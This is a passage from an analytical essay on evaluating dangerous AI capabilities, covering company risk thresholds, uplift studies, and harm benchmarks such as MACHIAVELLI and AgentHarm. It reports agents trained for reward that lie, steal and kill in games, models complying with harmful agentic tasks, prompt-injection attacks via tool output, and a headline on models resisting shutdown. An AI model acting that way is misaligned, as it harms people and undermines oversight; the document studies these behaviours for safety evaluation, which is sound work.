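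Still, a sensible company would think about benefits when deciding where to put the threshold. Suppose that safeguards cost *C*, including the useful work they prevent, and that they would avert a harm costing *L*. Let *p* be the probability that a model with a given score would lead to this harm if it had no safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if *pL* > *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / *L*

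Safeguards that cost $50 million are worthwhile against a harm that would cost $200 billion once *p* exceeds 1 in 4,000. Against a fraud that would cost $100 million, they are worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 1 in 2. The same score could therefore be acceptable for one ability and much too high for another. Nobody knows *p* precisely, and the companies say they rely on judgement. OpenAI refers to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google says its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

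### Persuasion

Persuasion shows how much depends on the definition of harm. Shevlane and colleagues described it as skill at shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and at getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Google DeepMind was developing tests of it at the time, including a game called Make-me-say, in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The obvious way to score the game is to count how often the person says it. This count is neutral about harm, because the same skill could serve a swindler or a nurse persuading a frightened patient to take his medicine.

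OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It said that its framework deals with severe harms, as it defines them, and that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It continued to study how persuasive its models are, investigate influence operations, and prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

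OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion off the list is understandable given its definition. A campaign of lies that wins an election may kill nobody, and the damage would be hard to price. Its effects also build up slowly, and people can change their minds. But the definition that Shevlane and colleagues used would have included such a campaign, because it covers harm to public discourse. A change of definition can therefore move persuasion on or off the list, even if beliefs about the models stay the same.

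The argument about society is weaker. If lawmakers need to act on AI persuasion, they need to know how persuasive the models are, which is a reason to keep measuring their persuasiveness and to publish the results.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories of risk, while others were worried. The same update dropped OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

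Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had added a category called "harmful manipulation" and said it had developed new tests with human participants. The category covers models with powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in "identified high stakes contexts". By this definition, a model that is very good at selling toothpaste would not count as dangerous, though a propagandist might need the same skill. An evaluator has to find out whether the skill carries over from one context to the other, and she can't learn that from a percentage score in a parlour game.

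OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework describes how OpenAI's practices fit the EU Code and Californian law, so OpenAI most likely included manipulation because the Code requires it.

### GPT-6 Astra

For cyber ability, which was never at risk of dropping off OpenAI's list, the difficult question was what should happen when a model crossed the highest threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had done so, making it the first model the company had rated Critical. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and write working attacks on them with little human direction.

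Under the 2025 framework, a model can reach that rating in two ways. It can produce working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" from previously unknown flaws, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Testers can count exploits neutrally, but the first definition also requires the systems to be *critical*. Breaking into a power station's computers would therefore count, while breaking into an equally well-defended computer game presumably wouldn't. This makes the threshold depend partly on who would get hurt. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave further room for judgement.

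The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* also reports that Astra finds more vulnerabilities than the best OpenAI model then available to the public, while using less computing power. OpenAI's measurement of this one ability was a reason to sell the model, because software companies could use it to check their own products, and also a reason to restrict it.

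The company planned to offer Astra to a limited group first. It also made the model less willing to comply with harmful cyber requests and said it would watch for signs that someone had bypassed its safeguards. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, admitted that these measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Some of that work would presumably involve repairing vulnerable software, so the safeguards can also weaken security.

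Giving different users different access is one way to reduce this drawback. Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could offer the public a model without the hazardous knowledge and keep the full version for approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument, that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. Anthropic's three tiers for security professionals work on the same principle. Under these arrangements, the company has to judge whether a customer is likely to cause harm, which it can't learn from testing the model, so the arrangements work only as well as the company knows its customers.

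The case also raises doubts about how binding a threshold is when the company that set it can change it. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the threshold. A critic could say that the company changed the rules just as they began to matter.

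In OpenAI's defence, it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and the halt was meant to last only until it had worked out the safeguards. It also accepted new monitoring that, by Constantin's estimate, needs about 20% extra computing. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI was holding back until it could meet the company's safety standards. Holding back a model is better evidence of restraint than the wording of any framework, but it also suggests that much depends on the company's case-by-case decisions.

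### Who chooses the harms

Companies have chosen which harms to base their tests on, apart from the four risks in the EU Code. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. The company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior officer usually make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The obvious objection is that the same organisation builds the model, lists the harms, words the thresholds and judges whether the model has crossed them. A company that sells chatbots has a commercial reason to leave persuasion off its list. There is no sign that this was OpenAI's motive, but outsiders have no good way to check.

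The objection also applies to how large a harm must be to count. If a model helped criminals take $500 from each of a million people, the total would be $500 million, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition, but the victims might well consider fraud the most serious thing a chatbot could do to them. OpenAI says it deals with smaller harms through other policies, and Anthropic says much the same. That division of labour is reasonable, but the public pays most attention to the dangers with formal thresholds, and the victims of fraud had no part in setting the limit.

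Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason for them to run tests. Shevlane and colleagues write that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because a company's own researchers understand the model's design and have deeper access to it. But choosing which harms to test for takes knowledge of epidemics, banks and elections more than of neural networks, so knowing the model is not much of a reason for developers to make that choice. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted governments to require external audits of highly capable models.

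Companies consult outsiders, and Anthropic has gone some way towards letting them judge its work. Its risk reports must state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so a reviewer can see the reasons for the list and dispute them. According to Anthropic's record of changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Without such a request, a full review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

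Governments could write the list instead. Anthropic says it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The EU Code is a step in that direction, but it isn't wholly independent of the companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like theirs served as a foundation for regulation in the European Union, California and New York. But European regulators departed from the companies' choices by including manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped and Anthropic's policy omits.

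Nussbaum and Sen disagreed about whether a philosopher or the public should choose the capabilities that a society protects. Sen's preference for public discussion has an additional argument in its favour when the choice is about harms, because the companies that sell the models might otherwise make it. However, Shevlane and colleagues warn that the datasets for these tests, and the methods for drawing out a model's best performance, could help an attacker, and Li and colleagues withheld their most sensitive questions for the same reason. The public can therefore debate whether to test for help with biological weapons, and how much help is too much, but it can't see all the questions. It would have to leave those to specialists, preferably ones who don't work for the company whose model is being tested.

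## Measuring what a system adds to people's ability to do harm or good

The companies' thresholds for weapons refer to what a person could do with a model's help, but a multiple-choice test like WMDP examines the model alone. To find out how much a model helps, evaluators have to test people both with it and with only the other tools available to them. They call the increase in what people can do with the model *uplift*.

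Uplift depends on the model, but also on what its users already know, what equipment they have and what they could have found with a search engine. A model can improve without giving beginners any more uplift if they can't follow its advice. If someone publishes a clear manual online, a model's uplift can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure harmful uplift as a matter of routine. They recommend giving the same tasks to people who have only search engines and other ordinary tools, to the AI system by itself, and to people working with the system. If *H*, *AI* and *HAI* stand for performance under these conditions, the uplift ratio is

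*U* = *HAI* / *H*

A ratio of 1 means the system made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, *S* = *HAI* / max(*H*, *AI*), which is above 1 only if people and the system do better together than either does alone. Suppose unaided people answer 20% of questions correctly, the system 60%, and people using the system 40%. Then *U* is 2 and *S* is about 0.67. The system doubled people's scores, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

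Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of practical virology, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, novices with language models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Some of those models may be newer than the ones the novices used, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, people could gain more uplift from the same models by learning to use them better.

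The ratio is easy to understand, but it hides the size of the gain. In this invented example, 10,000 people attempt each of two tasks:

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | *U* | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 5 | 4,000 |
| B | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 4 |

Four extra successes on task B are negligible if both tasks are forging concert tickets, but catastrophic if task B is starting an epidemic. The ratio is 5 in either case.

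When nobody succeeds without help, *H* is zero and *U* becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny, because the system has apparently enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. But a small study can easily produce a zero by chance. Suppose none of ten unaided people succeeds and one of ten assisted people does. *U* is infinite, but even if the system made no difference, a single success would occur in the assisted group half the time.

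The ratio also has a ceiling for people who are already good at a task. An expert who succeeds 60% of the time can't have a *U* above 1.67, even if the system makes her infallible. And when judges award marks, the ratio depends on where their scale starts. If everyone gets one mark just for handing something in, a rise from 2 to 4 marks gives a *U* of 2. Without that mark, the same work rises from 1 to 3 and *U* is 3. Publishing the scores behind the ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, lets readers notice these effects.

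### How large a study has to be

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, for example a *U* of 5, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. But their figures allow a 5% risk of either error, so an evaluator who thinks a miss is much worse should tolerate more false alarms. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should decide in advance how much uplift is acceptable, then test whether the true uplift is within that limit.

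Few of the earlier studies they reviewed could support such a claim. One compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found a *U* of 0.94. Another had eight people in each group. Anthropic ran two studies of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring bioweapons, and reported a *U* of 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other. Only the 2.1 result was statistically significant.

### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

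Like other tests of weapons risk, uplift studies use harmless *proxy tasks* in place of dangerous ones. A proxy is useful only if uplift on it predicts uplift on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task by a list of features, calculating how similar the tasks are, and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on similar ones.

In their illustration, the proxy is designing a way to make a benign protein, and the dangerous task is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They describe each task by 18 numbers, calculate a similarity of 0.78 and convert this into an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. They assume the constants used in the conversion, so the 88% only illustrates how the method would work. To estimate the constants, researchers would need to know the uplift on some dangerous tasks as well as on the proxies. For the worst tasks,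 they would have to extrapolate from less dangerous ones.

The two tasks in the illustration differ by at most 0.2 on difficulty, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four features that describe risk, such as how far the damage could spread. A good proxy is supposed to be less risky than the real task, so an index that includes risk marks it down for being safe. It would make more sense to compare the tasks by the skills they require and describe the harm separately.

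### Marginal risk and the remaining obstacles

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that NIST recommends looking at *marginal risk* in its guidance on misuse. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Like the uplift ratio, it requires a baseline without the model. But uplift on one task is only part of marginal risk, because an attack usually has several steps.

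Suppose an attack has two steps, and a model raises someone's chance of completing the first from 10% to 50%. If he has a 1% chance of completing the second, his chance of carrying out the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both increases are fivefold, but the first is 40 percentage points and the second is only 0.4. If he can't do the second step at all, the model has added no risk of this attack, however much it helped with the first.

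CSIS describes the same idea with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group, and the ladder is the money, skill, materials and contacts they can use to reach it. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges. A novice with the model still lacks most of the ladder, while a state with a nuclear industry may lack only what the model provides. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how many people would suffer from it.

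CSIS therefore wants evaluators to report the harm, who might cause it, the obstacle the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale or required skill, the obstacles that remain, and whether the same ability could help defenders. This is more informative than one ratio but harder to compare between models, and a test of volunteers can supply only part of it. CSIS mentions a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, though writing a protocol doesn't show that they could carry it out. The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, while the uplift ratio *U* compares chances of success. If 20% of people succeed without the model, 4.7 times the odds means that 54% succeed with it, a *U* of 2.7.

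### A trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other could use only the internet.

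The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a type of virus that is used in gene therapy.

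The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference could also be due to chance.

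Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Access therefore probably helps, but it may hinder slightly, and it is unlikely to much more than double the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance. People with language models also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step.

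The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for beginners using those models for eight weeks. A *U* of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, lies well outside the interval. But the trial is poor evidence that there was no uplift. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio for the core tasks from 0.79 to 1.18.

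The results are also hard to apply to real attackers, who would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the participants were given, and join up steps that the trial kept separate. But they might have more time, more training or better models. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The result surprised people because models had done so well on written tests. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One reason may be that laboratory work takes manual skill that text can't easily teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

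But the models' advice was also often wrong, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). The paper compares a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. Better models will correct errors of this kind sooner than they will teach a beginner to handle cells. So uplift may have grown since the trial, but a beginner with correct advice may still fail to finish the experiment. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

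This delay is a general problem with uplift studies, because a large trial takes months and developers release new models in the meantime. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. One trial of laboratory work is far too little data for this, and its results suggest that predictions from written tests could be much too high.

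### The ratio does not depend on harm

Like a percentage of correct answers, *U* is calculated the same way whether or not the task is harmful. Bakers could use it to measure how much a model improves their bread. An uplift study measures *harmful* uplift when researchers choose a harmful task, or a harmless one that stands in for it.

Growing cells and assembling DNA are ordinary skills for a laboratory assistant, so a university could have run the same laboratory trial to see whether language models help train its students. Its staff would have been disappointed by the result of 1.42, which a biosecurity official might find reassuring. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar pattern among researchers, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

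A judgement about harm can still affect how researchers test for uplift. The high power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend makes sense if the worst mistake is to miss a danger. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool may worry more about paying for one that doesn't work, and so may demand stronger evidence of uplift. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same data show an effect, because they are more worried about different mistakes.

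### Benefit to the user, limits for everyone else

Some philosophers and computer scientists have used Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach to judge AI by its effect on people's lives. Like uplift studies, this work is about what people can do with AI, but it also includes a view about which abilities matter.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a mathematical version. Let *Q* be the set of lives open to a person, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society around her. For each life *b* in the set, *r*(*b*) lists how much of each basic capability it gives her, such as health or control over her environment, and *θ* lists the minimum to which she is entitled. The lives that meet every minimum are

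*Q*\* = {*b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ*}

An action that affects her is permissible only if it leaves at least one life in *Q*\*. It must also leave her a life at least as good, by her own considered values, as each of the best ones she could have led before.

Suppose a shopkeeper has two basic capabilities, health and control over her property, each with a minimum score of 5. She can choose between a life that scores 7 for health and 6 for control, written (7, 6), and one that scores (5, 8). A criminal then uses a model to write software that locks her business records until she pays him. Her choices are now (7, 3), if she keeps her health and loses the shop, and (4, 6), if she works herself ill to save it. Neither life meets both minimums, so the attack was impermissible.

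The criminal, meanwhile, has gained. London and Heidari call a benefit *weak* if it only adds options of little importance, such as playing music without picking up one's phone. A benefit is *meaningful* if it improves someone's basic capabilities or helps her pursue what she values on reflection. If the criminal has thought carefully about his life and wants to be a rich extortionist, the model's help seems to meet the formal definition of a meaningful benefit. A separate principle rules it out, namely that people are free to pursue a reasonable plan of life only if it doesn't infringe the basic entitlements of others.

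The victim's loss therefore limits what people may do and isn't subtracted from the criminal's gain, because no benefit to him could make the attack permissible. These limits protect everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. Treating harm as a limit also avoids the awkward implication, discussed earlier in connection with Sen, that a wrongdoer's loss of freedom counts as a harm.

However, the requirement to preserve a person's best lives can't be applied exactly as the formula states it. It would forbid a software company from repairing the flaw that the extortionist was exploiting, because the repair takes away the life he most wanted. To avoid this, London and Heidari have to apply the formula only to plans that respect other people's entitlements, as their separate principle suggests. Someone then has to judge which plans those are before using the formula.

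Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use Nussbaum's list of central capabilities to exclude harmful capabilities. They give the example of becoming a hitman, which conflicts with human flourishing, so an AI tool that expanded this capability would get no credit. They consider a tool ethically controversial if it negatively affects the central capabilities.

Ratti and Graves's main practical advice is that auditors should ask which conversion factors, like the roads that make a bicycle useful, developers assumed users would have. A widely used American healthcare algorithm estimated how ill patients were from how much was spent on their care. Less was spent on patients who had trouble getting care, so the algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill White patients. Ratti and Graves also imagine a program that delivers meals to people with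 diabetes. The program may be useless to someone without a freezer or a microwave.

An average uplift ratio can hide such differences. A health tool might have a *U* of 1.8 for patients who live near a clinic and 1.0 for those who don't. If the two groups are the same size and start from the same level, the average is 1.4, even though half the patients gained nothing. Conversion factors matter for harm too. The participants in the laboratory trial had equipment and materials that most would-be attackers lack. A government would want to supply whatever users of a beneficial tool are missing, but keep some of the things needed to misuse a dangerous tool hard to get, for instance by having companies check orders for synthetic DNA.

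Neither of these approaches produces a score. London and Heidari say they don't intend their model for automated checks. Ratti and Graves propose that ethicists or social scientists inside a company discuss their findings with the developers. Their audit starts from the benefits a tool promises its users, so auditors might overlook people who never use it, such as the shopkeeper. These approaches are most useful for deciding whose abilities an uplift study should measure.

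### Whether to report benefits and victims' losses

Developers have good reason to measure beneficial uplift as well as harmful uplift. Safeguards prevent some useful work, and a developer who measures only how much a model helps attackers has no comparable evidence about that loss. CSIS includes help for defenders in its list for much the same reason.

Reporting both harm and benefit would add nothing, however, if the evaluator measured them with the same people and the same task. In the laboratory trial, both figures would be 1.42. The comparison is informative only if she tests the people who would do each kind of work on tasks typical of that work, such as inexperienced criminals writing exploits and hospital technicians repairing software. Even then, a *U* of 3 for the technicians doesn't cancel a *U* of 3 for the criminals, because the ratios don't show how many people are in each group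 or how much good or harm each success does. Companies might also choose flattering tasks for the beneficial half of the report, a risk that independent evaluators could reduce by choosing both sets of tasks.

Victims' losses are harder to include, though it would be odd to leave them out of the report altogether, since harmful uplift is harmful only because of what happens to victims. A study with proxy tasks has no victims, and the attacker's uplift is a poor guide to what they would lose. Suppose that 10% of attacks on a bank succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. The bank then uses the same model to repair its software, and the rates fall to 4% and 12%. *U* is 3 both before and after the repairs. But if all the attackers use AI, it has raised the customers' risk only from 10% to 12%, a much smaller change than a ratio of 3 suggests.

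Including an estimate of the victims' losses in the ratio would therefore be a mistake. Researchers can measure *U* by experiment, but the losses depend on guesses about how many people would attack, whom they would attack and how well the victims could defend themselves. An evaluator can instead state those assumptions next to the ratio, along with who would suffer and whether they would fall below a minimum such as security from assault. A reader who disagrees with the assumed number of attackers can then change it without repeating the trial.

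## Scoring harm and ability together

Researchers can only estimate what real victims would lose, but they can record the harm an AI system does in a game or a simulated office. They let the system work through a task and note how much it achieves and what damage it does. Some benchmarks report these as two numbers, and others report a *composite score*, which combines ability with harm, refusal or benefit in one number.

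### Points and violations in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a list, and earns points and achievements for reaching the game's goals. The benchmark measures harm separately from these rewards, as Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. Annotators labelled the actions, and the labels produce three kinds of score. Violations are scenes where the player breaks a moral rule, for instance by lying, stealing or killing. Disutility is the number of scenes where the player makes other characters worse off. Power covers money, physical energy, social standing and influence over other people's well-being.

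These definitions already contain value judgements. A player who grows rich through honest trade gets a worse power score, and a scene in which he insults someone adds as much to his disutility score as one in which he ruins them.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested several players on ten of the games. They report points as a percentage of those available, and harm on a scale where choosing at random scores 100.

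| Player | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent trained to maximise points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Agent trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Training for points alone more than doubled the points and raised every kind of harm by over 60%. Pan and colleagues designed the artificial conscience, a program that predicts how harmful each action is. If the prediction passes a limit, the training subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value. The agent trained this way scored only two points less than the one trained for points alone, and it avoided about nine-tenths of the extra violations. So most of the harm in these games earned the agent very few points. The language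 model in the table is Llama 2 7B, which is small and now very old, so its results aren't evidence about current models.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly summarises the original study as finding that agents trained to maximise reward behaved as if the ends justified the means, but that steering them with language models could make their behaviour both more competent and more ethical.

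Mujtaba and colleagues also tried steering trained agents away from one kind of wrong at a time. Agents that killed less tended to lie and spy more, probably because in the games the alternative to a serious wrong is often a milder one. Most people would consider it an improvement if an agent lied instead of killing someone, but a total that counts every violation equally would not change, so even a score for harm alone can hide a trade-off.

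*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) applied the same idea to newer models and 25 adventure games from the 1980s. Progress is the percentage of a game's checkpoints that the model reaches. Harm is the sum of severity ratings for its harmful actions, averaged over the games. GPT-5 made the most progress, reaching 70.0% of the checkpoints with the games' official hint booklets, and had a harm score of 21.8. Under the same conditions, Grok 4 and o3 made almost equal progress, at 61.4% and 60.4%, but Grok 4's harm score was 31.4 and o3's was 17.2, a difference that progress scores alone would not show.

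Harm scores add up over a run, and a model that keeps acting for longer has more opportunities to do harm, so Phan and colleagues recommend dividing the scores by the number of steps when runs differ in length. Their ratings count an action as harmful even if the player had a good reason for it.

### A harmful task and its harmless twin

A player in these games can usually pursue the goal by better or worse means. In Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues' *AgentHarm* (2024), the goal itself is harmful. The benchmark tests agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and email. It has 110 basic tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism. Variations in wording and detail bring the total to 440. In one task, the agent has to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and order one by email. The tools are simulated.

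Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. One harmful task is to order a forged passport, and its counterpart is to find a consulate's website and send an email reporting a lost passport. An agent that can't do the harmless task probably couldn't order a forged passport either, so its failure to order one would not be evidence of restraint.

The *harm score* is the average share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets, such as using the right tools in the right order and writing to the right address. Andriushchenko and colleagues included ability in this score because an agent that agrees to commit fraud but fails is less worrying than one that succeeds. They also report how often agents refuse and the harm score for runs without a refusal.

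In the original results, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful requests and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. Those models are long out of date, but how the numbers combine is still instructive. *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, ranks six models of the same generation from lowest to highest harm score.

| Model | Harm score | Refused | Harm score without refusals | Score on harmless tasks |
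|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 75.4% |
| o1 | 13.9% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 78.0% |
| o1-mini | 15.0% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 47.2% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 16.5% | 71.0% | 74.1% |

Llama ranks first, but it is also by far the worst at the harmless tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write tool requests in the required format. Claude refused more harmful requests than Llama but ranks below it because it did so well on the few it accepted. Its 92.0% score on those comes from only 12% of the tasks, though, and a model that refuses the worst requests may be left with easier ones. The harmless tasks are a more reliable measure of ability, and Claude is far ahead on them too.

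Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer case in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, where they ran three safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, came out safest on AgentHarm. But on a test of resistance to instructions hidden in a tool's output, attacks on it succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and when it judged records of other agents' behaviour, it called 96% of the harmless ones unsafe. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

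That makes the harm score a doubtful measure of what a model is inclined to do. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses it this way, with refusals as a complementary measure. Doing so is reasonable for comparing one model's behaviour under two conditions if its ability stays the same, but not for comparing models that differ in ability.

### What a product hides

AgentHarm's harm score is roughly the product of compliance and ability. Llama 3.1 405B complied with 19.9% of the harmful requests and scored 37.6% on those, and multiplying the two gives its harm score of 7.5%. For the other five models, the product is slightly lower than the harm score, probably because an agent can earn some credit before it refuses.

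Like the rate of working exploits in the earlier comparison of models A and B, a product can hide a large difference in ability. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one system has an ability of 0.9 and complies with a tenth of harmful requests, while another has an ability of 0.3 and complies with three-tenths:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09  and  0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Suppose one system has an ability score of 0.9 and complies with 10% of harmful requests, while a weaker system scores 0.3 and complies with 30%. Multiplying ability by compliance gives both a score of 0.09, which ranks them as equally dangerous. If their safeguards fail and both comply with everything, they score 0.9 and 0.3. Even a partial failure separates them. If compliance rises by ten percentage points, the able system's score doubles to 0.18, while the weaker system's rises to 0.12. If there is a one-in-ten chance that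 the safeguards fail completely, the expected scores are 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.171 for the able system and 0.111 for the weaker one. Only someone who was certain that the safeguards would hold should be indifferent between the two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly warns that the ceiling on harm rises as models become more capable in areas such as biology and hacking.

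The product is useful for measuring how much harmful work an unskilled user would get out of the system today just by asking. It is misleading as a measure of how dangerous the system is.

Scores based on success without harm have a similar weakness, because they can rate a harmful agent and a harmless one equally. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, checks whether an agent completed its task and whether it caused a specified harm. The *safe success rate* is the share of tasks completed without that harm. Suppose one agent completes 80% of its tasks but causes harm in a quarter of those, and another completes 60% and causes none. Both have a safe success rate of 60%, although a bank would much rather use the second agent. *VeriHarm-Bench* distinguishes them by also reporting task accuracy and the rate of harmful successes. An appendix adds the rate of harm whether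 or not the task succeeded, which matters because an agent could delete a customer's files and then fail to finish the task.

### Safety scores that follow ability

Anyone who combines ability and safety scores has to be sure that the safety score isn't just another measure of ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for many benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

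They then reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each score's *Spearman correlation* with the capability score. This compares the order in which two measures rank the models. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Ren and colleagues treat values below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

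| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, for research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 |
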